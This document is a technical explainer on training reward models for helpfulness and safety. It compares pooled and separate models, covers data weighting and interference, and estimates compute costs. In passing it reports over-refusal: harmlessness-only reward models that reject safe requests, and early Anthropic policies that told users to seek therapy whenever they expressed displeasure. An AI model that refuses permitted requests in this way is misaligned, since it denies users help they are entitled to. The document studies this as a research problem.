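So a developer can't use either result to calculate how many labels to buy. But the results do show that a developer can expect to need fewer labels when the safety dataset is small, the helpfulness dataset is many times larger, and the two judgements depend on a few common features. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (2020) also proved lower limits on the number of examples needed to find those features.

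### Why a single helpfulness label may not be enough

Both guarantees require the source tasks to be diverse. In the linear model, the tasks' weightings must together cover all $k$ combinations, and Du and colleagues' theorem requires at least $2k$ tasks, or ten when $k$ is 5. The developer in the running example has only one source task, helpfulness.

Suppose a response has two features, $a$, which measures how well it answers the question, and $h$, which measures how much hazardous detail it contains. Annotators judging helpfulness like detail, so their score is $a + 0.5h$. A safety head requires $h$ by itself, but helpfulness labels give only this sum, and $h$ can't be recovered from it no matter how many labels there are. Tripuraneni and colleagues make the general point that similar tasks teach only a "narrow slice of the representation".

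A real backbone starts with thousands of pretrained features and keeps most of them, not just the sum, after training on helpfulness. So transfer from a single label remains possible, but these theorems don't guarantee it.

A developer can make the source tasks more diverse by having annotators rate correctness, coherence and length separately, because each rating depends on a different weighting of the features. One overall helpfulness label might also count as several tasks if annotators judge code, medical advice and poetry by different standards.

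The source data must also contain the right kinds of response. Du and colleagues require the inputs for the source tasks to vary in every direction that the new task's inputs do, and the error grows as this coverage gets worse. Tripuraneni and colleagues make the stronger assumption that all tasks have the same input distribution. Helpfulness comparisons on ordinary requests violate both conditions, since almost none contain dangerous instructions or refusals. Having annotators also judge helpfulness on the 10,000 safety pairs, for $1,500 in the running example, would help fill this gap.

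### Learning from public preferences first

Training on preferences that people have already expressed online can also transfer to small datasets. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) called this preference-model pretraining in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They trained models on millions of pairs built from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits reverted as vandalism, then fine-tuned them on small datasets covering summaries, common-sense completions and five kinds of ethical judgement.

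With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra stage clearly improved accuracy in models above about 1 billion parameters but didn't appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models gained less. This shrinking benefit matches the theory, even though the public data had little obvious connection to most of the tests.

The form of the public data affected how much it helped. Askell and colleagues converted each ranked pair into two simpler examples, which taught the model to prefer the better text with a "good" label over the same text with a "bad" label, and the worse text with a "bad" label over the same text with a "good" one. This raised accuracy by an average of about 5 percentage points after fine-tuning on 500 pairs and 2 points after fine-tuning on 5,000. They think a model trained on rankings learns a whole order of quality, which it has to unlearn if the new task orders responses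 differently. An experiment on synthetic data supported this.

Safety training after helpfulness training could have this problem. If the helpfulness model ranks a detailed drug recipe above a refusal, the safety labels must reverse that ranking. Converting the helpfulness comparisons in the same way might reduce the damage, although none of the fine-tuning datasets in the 2021 study tested how an assistant should respond to harmful requests.

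*WorldPM* (2025) applied the idea at a much larger scale. It trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preference examples from public forums, then fine-tuned them on human preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples. The smallest of these is about the size of the safety dataset in the running example. The forum data improved results broadly, and by more than 5% on many of the important subtasks.

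Preference-model pretraining requires no new labels from the developer, and two separate reward models can start from the same pretrained model. The developer's own helpfulness data then has to add something that the millions of forum votes used in pretraining didn't.

### Training two heads on one backbone

The most direct recent test of joint training is a method called SMORM. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, started from a shortage like the one in the running example. Comparisons of overall quality are plentiful, but careful ratings of attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity are scarce. They put two heads on one backbone and trained everything together with the loss

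$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{D_S}\left[\log \sigma\left(w_S^\top \left(f(x, y_c) - f(x, y_r)\right)\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{D_M}\left\| W_M^\top f(x, y) - \mathbf{r} \right\|^2$$

Here $f(x, y)$ stands for the backbone's features for prompt $x$ and response $y$. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons $D_S$, where $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ is the rejected one and $w_S$ is the weights of the comparison head. The second term penalises the squared difference between the annotators' ratings $\mathbf{r}$ of the responses in $D_M$ and the outputs of the rating head, whose weights are $W_M$. The two datasets don't need to share prompts or responses. One pass through the backbone gives both heads' scores, and the developer can use either head alone or average their scores.

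Joint training greatly improved the rating head. The table shows its accuracy on RewardBench, overall and on the safety questions. The smaller dataset has 20,000 human-rated responses and 40,000 comparisons, and the larger has 240,000 GPT-rated responses and 400,000 comparisons.

| Base model | Data | Overall: ratings only | Overall: joint | Safety: ratings only | Safety: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
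| Gemma 2B | Smaller | 55.8 | 65.4 | 57.4 | 75.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Smaller | 66.0 | 79.9 | 54.3 | 83.6 |
| Gemma 2B | Larger | 50.6 | 63.6 | 46.1 | 61.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Larger | 76.3 | 80.7 | 68.6 | 86.4 |

Mistral's overall gain was 13.9 points with few ratings and 4.4 with many, as the theory would predict, but Gemma gained more with many ratings. The two datasets also differ in who rated the responses, so the results don't isolate the effect of dataset size.

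Some of the gain comes from the form of the loss rather than from transfer between objectives. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues converted the ratings into comparisons and trained both heads of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same judgements. The rating head still improved by 5.5 points on one dataset and 6.3 on the other, although the comparisons added no new information. Similarly, in *Pragma-VL*, adding a ranking loss to the helpfulness and harmlessness heads raised harmlessness accuracy from 87.9% to 92.6% on pairs with clearly different labels. With or without the ranking loss, the two heads shared a backbone and every response had both labels, so this experiment also can't show whether helpfulness data helps when safety labels are scarce.

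With the smaller dataset, joint training also raised the comparison head's accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions, from 64.9% to 80.5% for Mistral and from 66.2% to 81.1% for Gemma. With the larger dataset, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 78.8% for Gemma but fell from 86.7% to 85.9% for Mistral. Joint training therefore improved safety accuracy much more when comparisons were fairly scarce.

Zhang and colleagues also compared SMORM with the combined score of two separately trained models, one trained on comparisons and the other on ratings. They used each method to train a Gemma policy, and to pick the best of several responses, on prompts unlike those in the reward models' training data. A larger reward model's scores served as a proxy for true quality. When picking responses, the combined score did worse than a single model trained on comparisons, because the weak rating model made it less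 accurate. SMORM did better than either. A developer could have the same trouble when adding a poorly trained safety model's score to a good helpfulness score.

A SMORM model with 7 billion parameters scored 89.0 on RewardBench, effectively tying with a 70-billion-parameter model that scored 88.8. Both were trained on the same 20,000 rated responses, but the smaller model also learned from 40,000 comparisons. On safety alone, the larger model was ahead, at 92.8 against 91.6. Even so, the overall tie suggests that extra comparisons can make up for a great deal of scale. An 8-billion-parameter SMORM model scored 90.4, the same as an earlier model of that size trained on 585,400 rated responses.

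### Whether the two scores agree on harmful prompts

Zhang and colleagues support these results with two theorems. The first concerns a response's comparison score $r_S$ and its average attribute score $\bar{r}_M$. Once training has converged, there are constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$ for which

$$\bar{r}_M(x, y) \ge c\, r_S(x, y) - \varepsilon$$

For example, if $c$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a response with a comparison score of 2 must have an average attribute score of at least 0.8. The plentiful comparisons therefore set a minimum for the scores that the model was supposed to learn from the scarce ratings. The second theorem states that, with enough data, each head makes smaller errors after joint training than after training alone.

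Both theorems assume that the two kinds of score are positively correlated, or at least not negatively correlated overall. The constant $c$ is proportional to that correlation, so if the correlation is zero, the floor is the same for every response and provides no useful guarantee. The second theorem also assumes that one set of backbone weights is correct for both heads. Under that assumption, it isn't surprising that more data improves the estimate of those weights.

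The first assumption is reasonable for quality attributes, since people generally prefer responses that are more correct and more coherent. Safety is different because the most helpful answer to a harmful prompt is often the most dangerous one. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) measured how badly helpfulness and safety can conflict. They trained small reward models on either the helpfulness or the harmlessness half of Anthropic's public data, then tested whether each model scored the right response higher.

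| Correct behaviour | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a dangerous request | 0.2% | 95.8% |
| Refuse to write offensive content | 18.7% | 99.0% |
| Refuse an unsafe request (XSTest) | 11.5% | 98.7% |
| Answer a safe request that looks unsafe (XSTest) | 91.4% | 5.8% |

Choosing between two responses at random would give 50% accuracy, so 0.2% means that the helpfulness models almost always scored the wrong response higher on dangerous requests. The positive correlation that SMORM needs clearly fails on these prompts, so the lower bound on the safety score no longer holds.

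A reward model's features can transfer even when its scores don't. A model that is wrong 99.8% of the time reliably distinguishes refusals from full answers but scores them in the wrong order. A separate safety head could reverse that order without changing the backbone. Tanwar and Atanasova also found that the most active neurons in the two kinds of model overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% by chance, although the shared neurons often pushed scores in opposite directions.

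Reversing every score would not produce a good safety model, though, because the model would reject the safe requests in the last row of the table, as the harmlessness models did. The head must reverse the order only when the request is harmful, so it needs a feature that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Helpfulness comparisons on ordinary requests do not train the backbone to develop that feature. A chat checkpoint may already have it. If not, the backbone must learn it from the safety labels.

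Helpfulness data is therefore most likely to help a reward model judge the quality of safe responses, such as whether a refusal includes a reason or offers an alternative. It seems much less likely to teach the model to spot a disguised request for a weapon. These tests used models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, which are tiny by current standards, so a large chat model might separate the two kinds of request better from the start.

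### Sharing data without sharing a model

Meta's Llama 2 is an older example of mixing the data while keeping the reward models separate. Touvron and colleagues trained the helpfulness model on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of other data, drawn from Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets. They trained the safety model on Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, with helpfulness data making up 10% of the mix. They chose these proportions after extensive experiments.

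The 10% helpfulness data was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe. This is to be expected, because annotators choosing between two safe responses have little besides quality to compare.

| Test set | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta safety | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Meta helpfulness | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 55.4% | 72.0% |

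Each model did best on its own objective. The helpfulness model was only 1.7 points behind on Meta's safety test, but the safety model was 7 points behind on Meta's helpfulness test and not far above chance. The training mixtures probably explain the difference, since the helpfulness model was trained on plenty of safety data and the safety model on only a little helpfulness data. Tanwar and Atanasova's helpfulness models were trained on no harmlessness data and got dangerous requests almost entirely wrong, which supports this explanation.

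The gap between the two models on safety is small on average but larger on the clearest cases. When annotators had marked one response as significantly better, the safety model was right 94.3% of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9%, so the helpfulness model made nearly twice as many mistakes. Developers probably want to avoid these mistakes most.

Meta's results show that a developer can keep two models and still let each learn from the other's data. The safety model's overall gain is unclear, because Meta didn't publish the accuracy of a safety model trained without helpfulness data. The approach is cheap to try because the developer has already paid for the helpfulness labels. In the running example, a 10% share means adding about 1,100 helpfulness comparisons, or about 1% of the helpfulness dataset, to the 10,000 safety comparisons.

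### The missing learning curve

The natural way to settle the question is to train safety models on increasing numbers of safety labels, with and without helpfulness data, and plot their accuracy. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a curve from 2025 or 2026. Askell and colleagues varied the size of the small dataset in 2021, but their large dataset came from public forums. Touvron and colleagues plotted accuracy as their preference data accumulated, but did not vary the amount of safety data on its own. SMORM's scarce labels measured quality rather than safety, and its two datasets differed in source as well as size.

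A developer could run the experiment on data they already have. In the running example, they might train safety models on 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 comparisons, starting from the chat checkpoint. They would then train one model on the 100,000 helpfulness comparisons and continue training five copies of it, one on each of the same safety sets. Training would process 138,000 comparisons in total, only about a quarter more than one pass over the full dataset. Confirming small differences would require repeated runs, since reward models trained on the same data can differ.

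The test set should separate pairs with one unsafe response from pairs with two safe ones, and should include harmless requests that look dangerous. Otherwise, better judgement of polite refusals could hide worse judgement of real hazards. If the copies trained on helpfulness were as accurate on every part of the test set with 2,500 safety comparisons as the others were with 10,000, the developer could cut the next round of safety labelling by three quarters. With expert annotators, this would reduce the cost of that round from $75,000 to $18,750.

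## When training on both objectives makes the scores worse

A reward model that learns from both helpfulness and safety judgements can end up worse at predicting either, which researchers call "interference". Suppose someone asks how to get into a neighbour's house without a key. One response explains how to pick the lock, and another declines and asks whether the neighbour needs help. An annotator judging helpfulness would probably prefer the instructions, and an annotator judging safety would prefer the refusal.

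Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, scored the same pairs of responses with a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model to measure how often the objectives conflict. The two models ranked the responses in the same order for only 26.0% of pairs in Anthropic's data and 26.1% in BeaverTails. Unrelated scores would give the same order about half the time, so these scores were negatively related. Human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict less often, since a model trained only on helpfulness isn't trained to mark down dangerous answers.

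### Recognising the kind of prompt

If annotators judge every pair for both helpfulness and safety, the two labels on a pair can contradict each other, and no single score can satisfy both. Labels don't directly conflict when annotators judge the two qualities on different prompts, but a pooled reward model then has to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. For example, lock-picking instructions can score well when users are locked out of their own house and badly when they want to rob someone else's. Bai and colleagues suggest that their pooled models may have learned to classify the prompt first and then score the response accordingly.

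Large models can often distinguish red-teaming prompts from helpfulness prompts. Bai and colleagues measured how far each prompt's features were from those of typical helpfulness prompts. In their 52-billion-parameter model, a randomly chosen red-teaming prompt was further away than a randomly chosen helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time, even though the method used no harmful examples. Adding ten harmful examples raised this to 94%. With the same ten examples, a model of only 13 million parameters reached 86%.

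Those helpfulness prompts were ordinary requests, though, and weren't written to look dangerous. A harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", is harder to classify, and a pooled model that misclassifies it will apply the wrong standard to every response to it.

### What a tenfold imbalance does

In the running example, helpfulness supplies 100,000 comparisons and safety 10,000, so safety makes up only 9% of the training loss. A simplified calculation shows how this can affect the scores. Suppose that every comparison sets a full answer against a refusal, and that annotators prefer the full answer 90% of the time on ordinary prompts and 10% of the time on harmful ones. A reward model that couldn't tell the prompts apart would learn the overall average:

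$$\frac{0.9 \times 100{,}000 + 0.1 \times 10{,}000}{110{,}000} \approx 0.83$$

It would therefore favour the full answer even when the prompt was harmful. The developer could multiply the safety loss by a weight $w$, so that each safety comparison counted $w$ times. If the model also recognises the kind of prompt correctly with probability $q$, its prediction for prompts that look harmful becomes

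$$P(\text{full answer preferred}) = \frac{0.9(1-q) \times 100{,}000 + 0.1\,q\,w \times 10{,}000}{(1-q) \times 100{,}000 + q\,w \times 10{,}000}$$

| Prompts recognised correctly | Safety weight 1 | Safety weight 3 | Safety weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 99% | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The correct figure for a harmful prompt is 0.10. At a weight of 1, a model that classifies 90% of prompts correctly still slightly favours the full answer, because it classifies 10,000 ordinary prompts as harmful but only 9,000 harmful ones. Raising the weight to 3 fixes this, but the model then wrongly favours refusals for those 10,000 ordinary prompts too. If the model classifies 99% of prompts correctly, the weight makes little difference.

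Imbalance in real data should do less damage than this. Most helpfulness comparisons are between two full answers, so they teach the model little about whether to reward or penalize refusals.

### Weighting and resampling

Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, write the usual training objective as

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_{z \in D_i} L(\theta, z)$$

where $D_i$ is the dataset for objective $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. Setting every $\alpha_i$ to 1 gives a larger dataset more influence. Setting $\alpha_i$ to $1/|D_i|$ gives each objective equal influence, which in the running example means weighting safety ten times as heavily. That can also be a poor choice if one objective is much easier to learn, since the model keeps spending effort on something it already does well.

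A developer can get the same balance by sampling safety comparisons more often. On average, this pushes the model in the same direction as weighting, but it takes more compute. Weighting safety by 10 still takes one pass over 110,000 comparisons. Sampling equally from both datasets while using all the helpfulness data means processing 200,000, and the model trains on each safety comparison ten times, so it may start to memorise them. Weighting avoids the repetition but lets one mistaken safety label count as much as ten helpfulness labels.

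Corrado and colleagues' method adjusts the balance between objectives during training. They first train a specialist model on each dataset and record its loss on every example. Then they train one model on everything, giving more weight to whichever objective is furthest behind its specialist. This improved average performance by up to 9.42% over plain pooling. For reward models, however, the developer would have to train both separate models before the pooled one, at least doubling the training compute.

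A simpler remedy, sampling equally from each dataset, may work nearly as well. When Zephyr-7B was trained on a general helpfulness dataset and PKU-SafeRLHF, plain pooling hurt its results on a helpfulness benchmark, while equal sampling did about as well as the adaptive methods. Those experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss directly to the policy, without a separate reward model. The same imbalance affects reward-model training, but the best remedy there could differ.

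### When the majority's preferences take over

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, studied what one reward model learns from people who want different things. They proved that if everyone prefers safe behaviour to unsafe behaviour, a model trained on unlimited data will too, however unevenly people contribute. Where people disagree, a large enough majority determines the whole ranking. This is guaranteed once the majority's share of the data exceeds

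$$\frac{|T| - 1}{N + |T|}$$

where $|T|$ is the number of behaviours and $N$ is the smallest number that the majority ranks between any two on which people disagree.

Suppose the helpfulness and safety annotators disagree about two adjacent responses in a helpfulness ranking of ten. $N$ is then 0 and the threshold is 90%. Helpfulness supplies 90.9% of the comparisons in the running example, so the pooled model would follow the helpfulness ranking entirely. The theorem assumes that the model has no information about which group made each judgement. For a real reward model, the prompt is a strong clue when annotators judge the objectives on different prompts, but gives no clue when they judge the same pairs.

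A developer could avoid the conflict by telling helpfulness annotators to rank any safe response above any unsafe one. Imbalance would then do no harm on those pairs, at least with unlimited data. However, annotators would again be weighing two qualities in one judgement, which can confuse them.

Lin and Brown's experiments mostly used simulated robots. In six environments, they trained one reward model on preferences that mixed safety with users' own goals and another on safety preferences alone, then added each model's score to the reward for a new task. They scaled task performance so that 1 matched a method given the true safety rules, and violations so that 1 matched a method that ignored safety. With the safety-only model, performance averaged 1.04 and violations averaged 0.01, compared with 0.82 and 0.05 with the mixed model.

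When one group contributed ten times as much data as the others, the mixed reward model still scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour but overrated whatever the majority wanted. This supports separate safety labels, but the result comes from steering a simulated robot, which is very different from judging a refusal. The only language test had a single query and three categories of response.

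### Anthropic's experiments in 2022

Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data. The mixtures ranged from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10 percentage points. Each contained 42,000 comparisons, so differences between mixtures reflect the proportions and not the amount of data.

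Models trained entirely on one objective scored far below chance on the other. Mixing in some data for the other objective fixed this, and the larger models did well on both across a wide range of proportions. The smaller models were more sensitive to the mixture, and their scores peaked more clearly at intermediate proportions.

They then kept the full dataset and multiplied the harmlessness loss by 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10. Raising this weight from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter model. This matches the simplified calculation above, where the weight matters less as the model gets better at recognising prompts.

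Weights of 2 or 3 gave better average accuracy than 1. Most of the paper's experiments used about 96,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. If this one did too, a weight of 2.2 on the harmlessness comparisons would have given the two sets equal total weight. By the same calculation, the weight in the running example would be about 10, but a developer should also try lower values, because there are far fewer safety labels and errors in them would count for more.

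Pooling also affected calibration. Reward models trained only on helpfulness were well calibrated. When the gap between two scores implied a 75% chance that annotators would prefer one response, they did so about 75% of the time. Pooled models were slightly under-confident. Their scores were closer together than their accuracy justified, perhaps because they sometimes could not clearly distinguish the kinds of prompt.

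Combining two datasets doesn't always cause these problems. Bai and colleagues found that large reward models trained on summarisation data along with helpfulness and harmlessness data did as well on each as models trained separately. Training on summarisation doesn't reverse the ranking of responses that the model learns from the other data.

A good pooled reward model can still lead to an unbalanced policy. Some of Anthropic's early policies told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data while their helpfulness scores could still rise, probably because refusing is easier to learn than giving a good answer. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly solved the problem. The developer therefore has to balance the prompts used to train the policy as well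 as the comparisons used to train the reward model.

### Fifty-four small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova have done the most detailed recent study of interference in reward models. On each of six backbones, they trained a helpfulness model, a harmlessness model and a pooled model, repeating each with three random seeds for a total of 54 models. They ran 25 tests from three reward-model benchmarks, 17 for helpfulness and 8 for harmlessness.

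They concluded that pooled models often do worse than models trained on one objective. Their main evidence is a measure called retention, which is the pooled model's accuracy on the test pairs that at least one single-objective model got right. Retention averaged 0.62 on the harmlessness tests and 0.57 on the helpfulness tests, so the pooled models got around 40% of those pairs wrong.

Retention sets a very high standard. If one model always prefers refusals and another always prefers answers, one of them will be right on every choice between an answer and a refusal, although neither can recognise a harmful request. A pooled model that was right on 75% of these choices would have a retention of only 0.75, despite being far more useful than either.

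The single-objective models behaved rather like this in the XSTest results given earlier, which the table sets beside those of the pooled model.

| Reward model | Refuse unsafe requests | Answer safe requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Pooled | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |
| Both separate models, with perfect routing | 98.7% | 91.4% | 95.0% |

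The pooled model is the best single model here. The harmlessness model scores higher than the pooled model on the eight harmlessness tests taken together (70.8% against 60.6%), but most of those tests reward refusals, which the harmlessness model prefers almost everywhere.

Tanwar and Atanasova didn't test two separate models working together, so the last row of the table shows what their results imply if every unsafe request went to the harmlessness model and every safe one to the helpfulness model. Real routing would make mistakes, but two separate models would still beat the pooled one if the routing was right more than 77% of the time and its mistakes were unrelated to the reward models' own errors.

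A developer training a policy can easily meet this requirement, because they can choose and label the prompts in advance. *DeepSeek-R1* assigned prompts to a helpfulness or a safety set in this way. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* also recommends using a safety reward for harmful prompts and a helpfulness reward for harmless ones, rather than a single preference reward. Its recommendation is based on training a policy of 1.5 billion parameters.

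The pooled models also had more training data, about 161,000 comparisons, while each single-objective model trained only on its own share. The pooled models still did worse on some tests, which strengthens the case that the two objectives interfered with each other. But helpfulness comparisons outnumbered harmlessness comparisons by nearly three to one, so giving safety more weight might have prevented some of the missed refusals.

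### Where the conflict occurs inside the model

To find out why pooling lowered the scores, Tanwar and Atanasova tested what the overlapping neurons described earlier do in the pooled model. They ablated (switched off) groups of the neurons most associated with each objective.

| Neurons switched off | Change on harmlessness tests | Change on helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both objectives | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
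| Harmlessness only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

The shared neurons clearly mattered most. With a 50% overlap, the shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, so it should have a larger effect, but its effect on the harmlessness tests was more than eight times as large.

Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether shared neurons hold features useful for both objectives, which would help transfer. They copied the neurons' activity from each single-objective model into the pooled model (activation patching). They scored a test +1 if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect. On the harmlessness tests, shared neurons averaged −0.50, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons.

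So the same neurons seem to push the pooled model towards refusing or answering, depending on which objective trained them. The evidence is much weaker for helpfulness, where shared neurons averaged −0.04 and random ones +0.09. The stronger result also comes from only eight tests. If it holds in larger models, giving the two objectives separate heads might not prevent interference, because the conflict occurs in the backbone.

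### Whether larger models solve the problem

The largest backbone in the study had 1.7 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as the backbone in the running example. Even within this range, size made a large difference. The table gives results for the SmolLM2 family. The second column gives the average accuracy of the two separate models, each tested on held-out comparisons for its own objective, and the remaining columns are for pooled models.

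| Backbone | Separate models, held-out data | Pooled, held-out data | Refuse dangerous requests | Refuse unsafe requests (XSTest) | Answer safe requests (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 70.5% | 64.4% | 15.3% | 69.7% | 66.1% |
| 360 million | 72.5% | 68.5% | 35.7% | 89.6% | 67.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 74.1% | 73.2% | 69.0% | 98.1% | 68.1% |

On held-out data, the drop in score from pooling shrank from about 6 points to 1. The GPT-2 models didn't show the same trend, although results for the largest one varied widely between runs.

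The larger pooled models still had weaknesses that their average scores don't show. At 1.7 billion parameters, the pooled model refused unsafe XSTest requests almost as reliably as the harmlessness model, but it was right on only 68.1% of the safe ones, compared with 95.6% for the helpfulness model. On these safe requests, it was barely better than the 135-million-parameter pooled model. On dangerous requests, it was still 31 points behind the harmlessness model. Two separate models with good routing would therefore still do much better on difficult prompts, though the routing would now have to be right about 84% of the time to beat the pooled model.

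No published study seems to compare pooled and separate reward models for helpfulness and safety on backbones of 7 billion parameters or more. The closest evidence comes from policies trained with DPO. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama 3 model on safety data, helpfulness data or both.

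| Training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| Both together | 99.5% | 54.4% |

Training on either objective alone lowered the score on the other, so the two still conflict at this size. Training on both raised both scores, but lost most of the helpfulness gain that came from training on helpfulness alone. The combined run also chose its training pairs from 16 new responses per prompt, so pooling may not be the only reason for the difference. Using 64 responses instead of 16 made almost no difference.

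Huang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the prompts. When a prompt is purely about safety, the policy can be safe by giving a useless refusal, and over 30% of its responses to such prompts got the lowest helpfulness score. They rewrote prompts to combine a harmful request with a legitimate one, so that a good response had to be both safe and useful. Training on these prompts raised the average score by 4.6%. Mixed prompts could also help a pooled reward model, because comparisons between responses to them would train it to score both qualities at once.

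Other results are more favourable to pooling. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025), training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for helpfulness improved its helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while training it for either harmlessness or honesty weakened the other. Whether training on one objective helps or hurts another may depend on the data, since a model can learn something about safety from a helpfulness dataset that includes some polite refusals.

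Some recent large-scale training also uses a single judge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that scores responses to both harmful and harmless requests in context, with safety tasks fixed at 5% of the reinforcement learning mixture. Under the same safety training, a more capable model responded much better to permissible requests, but with a trade-off in refusing harmful ones. The small pooled reward models, by contrast, got better at refusals but barely improved on safe requests. A larger model evidently doesn't always improve on both.

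### A check with equal label budgets

A developer can compare the two designs using labels they already have. In the running example, they would train a pooled model on all 110,000 comparisons and two separate models, one on the 100,000 helpfulness comparisons and one on the 10,000 safety comparisons. All three models should start from the same checkpoint. For one pass over the data, both designs use the same amount of training.

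For a fair comparison, the developer should try safety weights of 1, 3 and 10 when training the pooled model. The separate models need a rule for combining their scores. The developer could use a classifier to send each prompt to one model, or put the scores on a common scale and add them. The developer should choose both the weight and the rule on validation data, trying the same number of settings for each.

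The final test needs three sets of pairs:

- harmful prompts, with a safe response against an unsafe one
- ordinary harmless prompts, with a better answer against a worse one
- borderline prompts, both safe requests that look dangerous and dangerous requests that look innocent

Labeling a thousand pairs in each set would cost about $2,250 at the wages assumed earlier. The developer should report the result for each set separately, as with the proposed learning curve.

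Both designs score the same pairs, so only the pairs on which they disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on 100 of the 1,000 pairs in a set, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{100}}{1{,}000} = 1 \text{ percentage point}$$

and a difference of less than 2 points could easily be chance. Training each version three times would show how much the results vary between runs. With three safety weights, the whole check takes the equivalent of twelve passes over the 110,000 comparisons.

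The developer should also score the separate models with perfect routing, where each test prompt goes to the model for its known type. If the separate models beat the pooled model with perfect routing but lose with the real classifier, improving the classifier would help more than training new reward models. If they lose even with perfect routing, the pooled model is probably learning something useful from the combined data, and the developer has little reason to add a second backbone.

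## Compute and memory for reward models that output a number

A developer with two reward models has to train both and then run both throughout reinforcement learning. Two rules of thumb give the computation: reading text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and training on it takes about 6. An operation is one addition or one multiplication. When a model reads a token, it multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2 operations per weight. Training includes the same forward pass, followed by a backward pass that works out how each weight should change. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, put the backward pass at about twice the cost of the forward pass, which adds another 4. For a model with $N$ parameters and a text of $T$ tokens,

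$$C_{\text{read}} = 2NT, \qquad C_{\text{train}} = 6NT$$

These rules leave out the operations needed to compare each token with the others in its context. Besta and colleagues' fuller formula includes them, adding $2Lsd$ operations per token when the model reads text, where $L$ is the number of layers, $s$ the length of the text and $d$ the number of features per token. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which has 32 layers and 4,096 features, this adds about 1% at 800 tokens and about 50% at 32,000. The rules therefore suit the running example but would underestimate the compute needed to score a reasoning model's full reasoning.

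### Training the reward models

Each comparison in the running example has two responses, and the reward model reads the prompt again with each one. The 110,000 comparisons therefore come to 176 million tokens, and one pass over them with an 8-billion-parameter model takes

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (1.76 \times 10^8) \approx 8.4 \times 10^{18} \text{ operations}$$

Splitting the data between two models of the same size leaves this total unchanged unless some comparisons go to both.

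| Arrangement | Comparisons read | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 110,000 | 8.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Two models, each on its own data | 100,000 + 10,000 | 8.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Two models with some shared data, roughly as for Llama 2 | 110,000 + 11,100 | 9.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Two models, both on every comparison | 110,000 + 110,000 | 17 × 10¹⁸ |

All of these are cheap. The H800, a GPU (graphics processor) that Nvidia makes for AI work, can do about 990 trillion operations a second at best. If it reaches 40% of that in practice and rents for $3 an hour, one pass over the data takes about 6 GPU-hours and costs $18. Training both models on everything costs $35, compared with at least $82,500 for the labels.

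Real training can be much less efficient. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 76,300 of Anthropic's comparisons in 2 hours 26 minutes, using 16 older V100 GPUs. Based on the average lengths they give, each GPU did only about 14 trillion useful operations a second. At that rate, the running example would take 166 GPU-hours and cost about $500 at the same hourly price, which is still well under 1% of the labelling cost.

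Tuning requires repeated runs, but the total cost remains small. Ten trial runs with different learning rates or data proportions would cost about $180 at the H800 rate. The learning-curve experiment proposed earlier would cost about $22, and the twelve-pass comparison of pooled and separate models about $210. Testing costs even less, because scoring 3,000 test pairs takes less than 1% of the operations of one training run.

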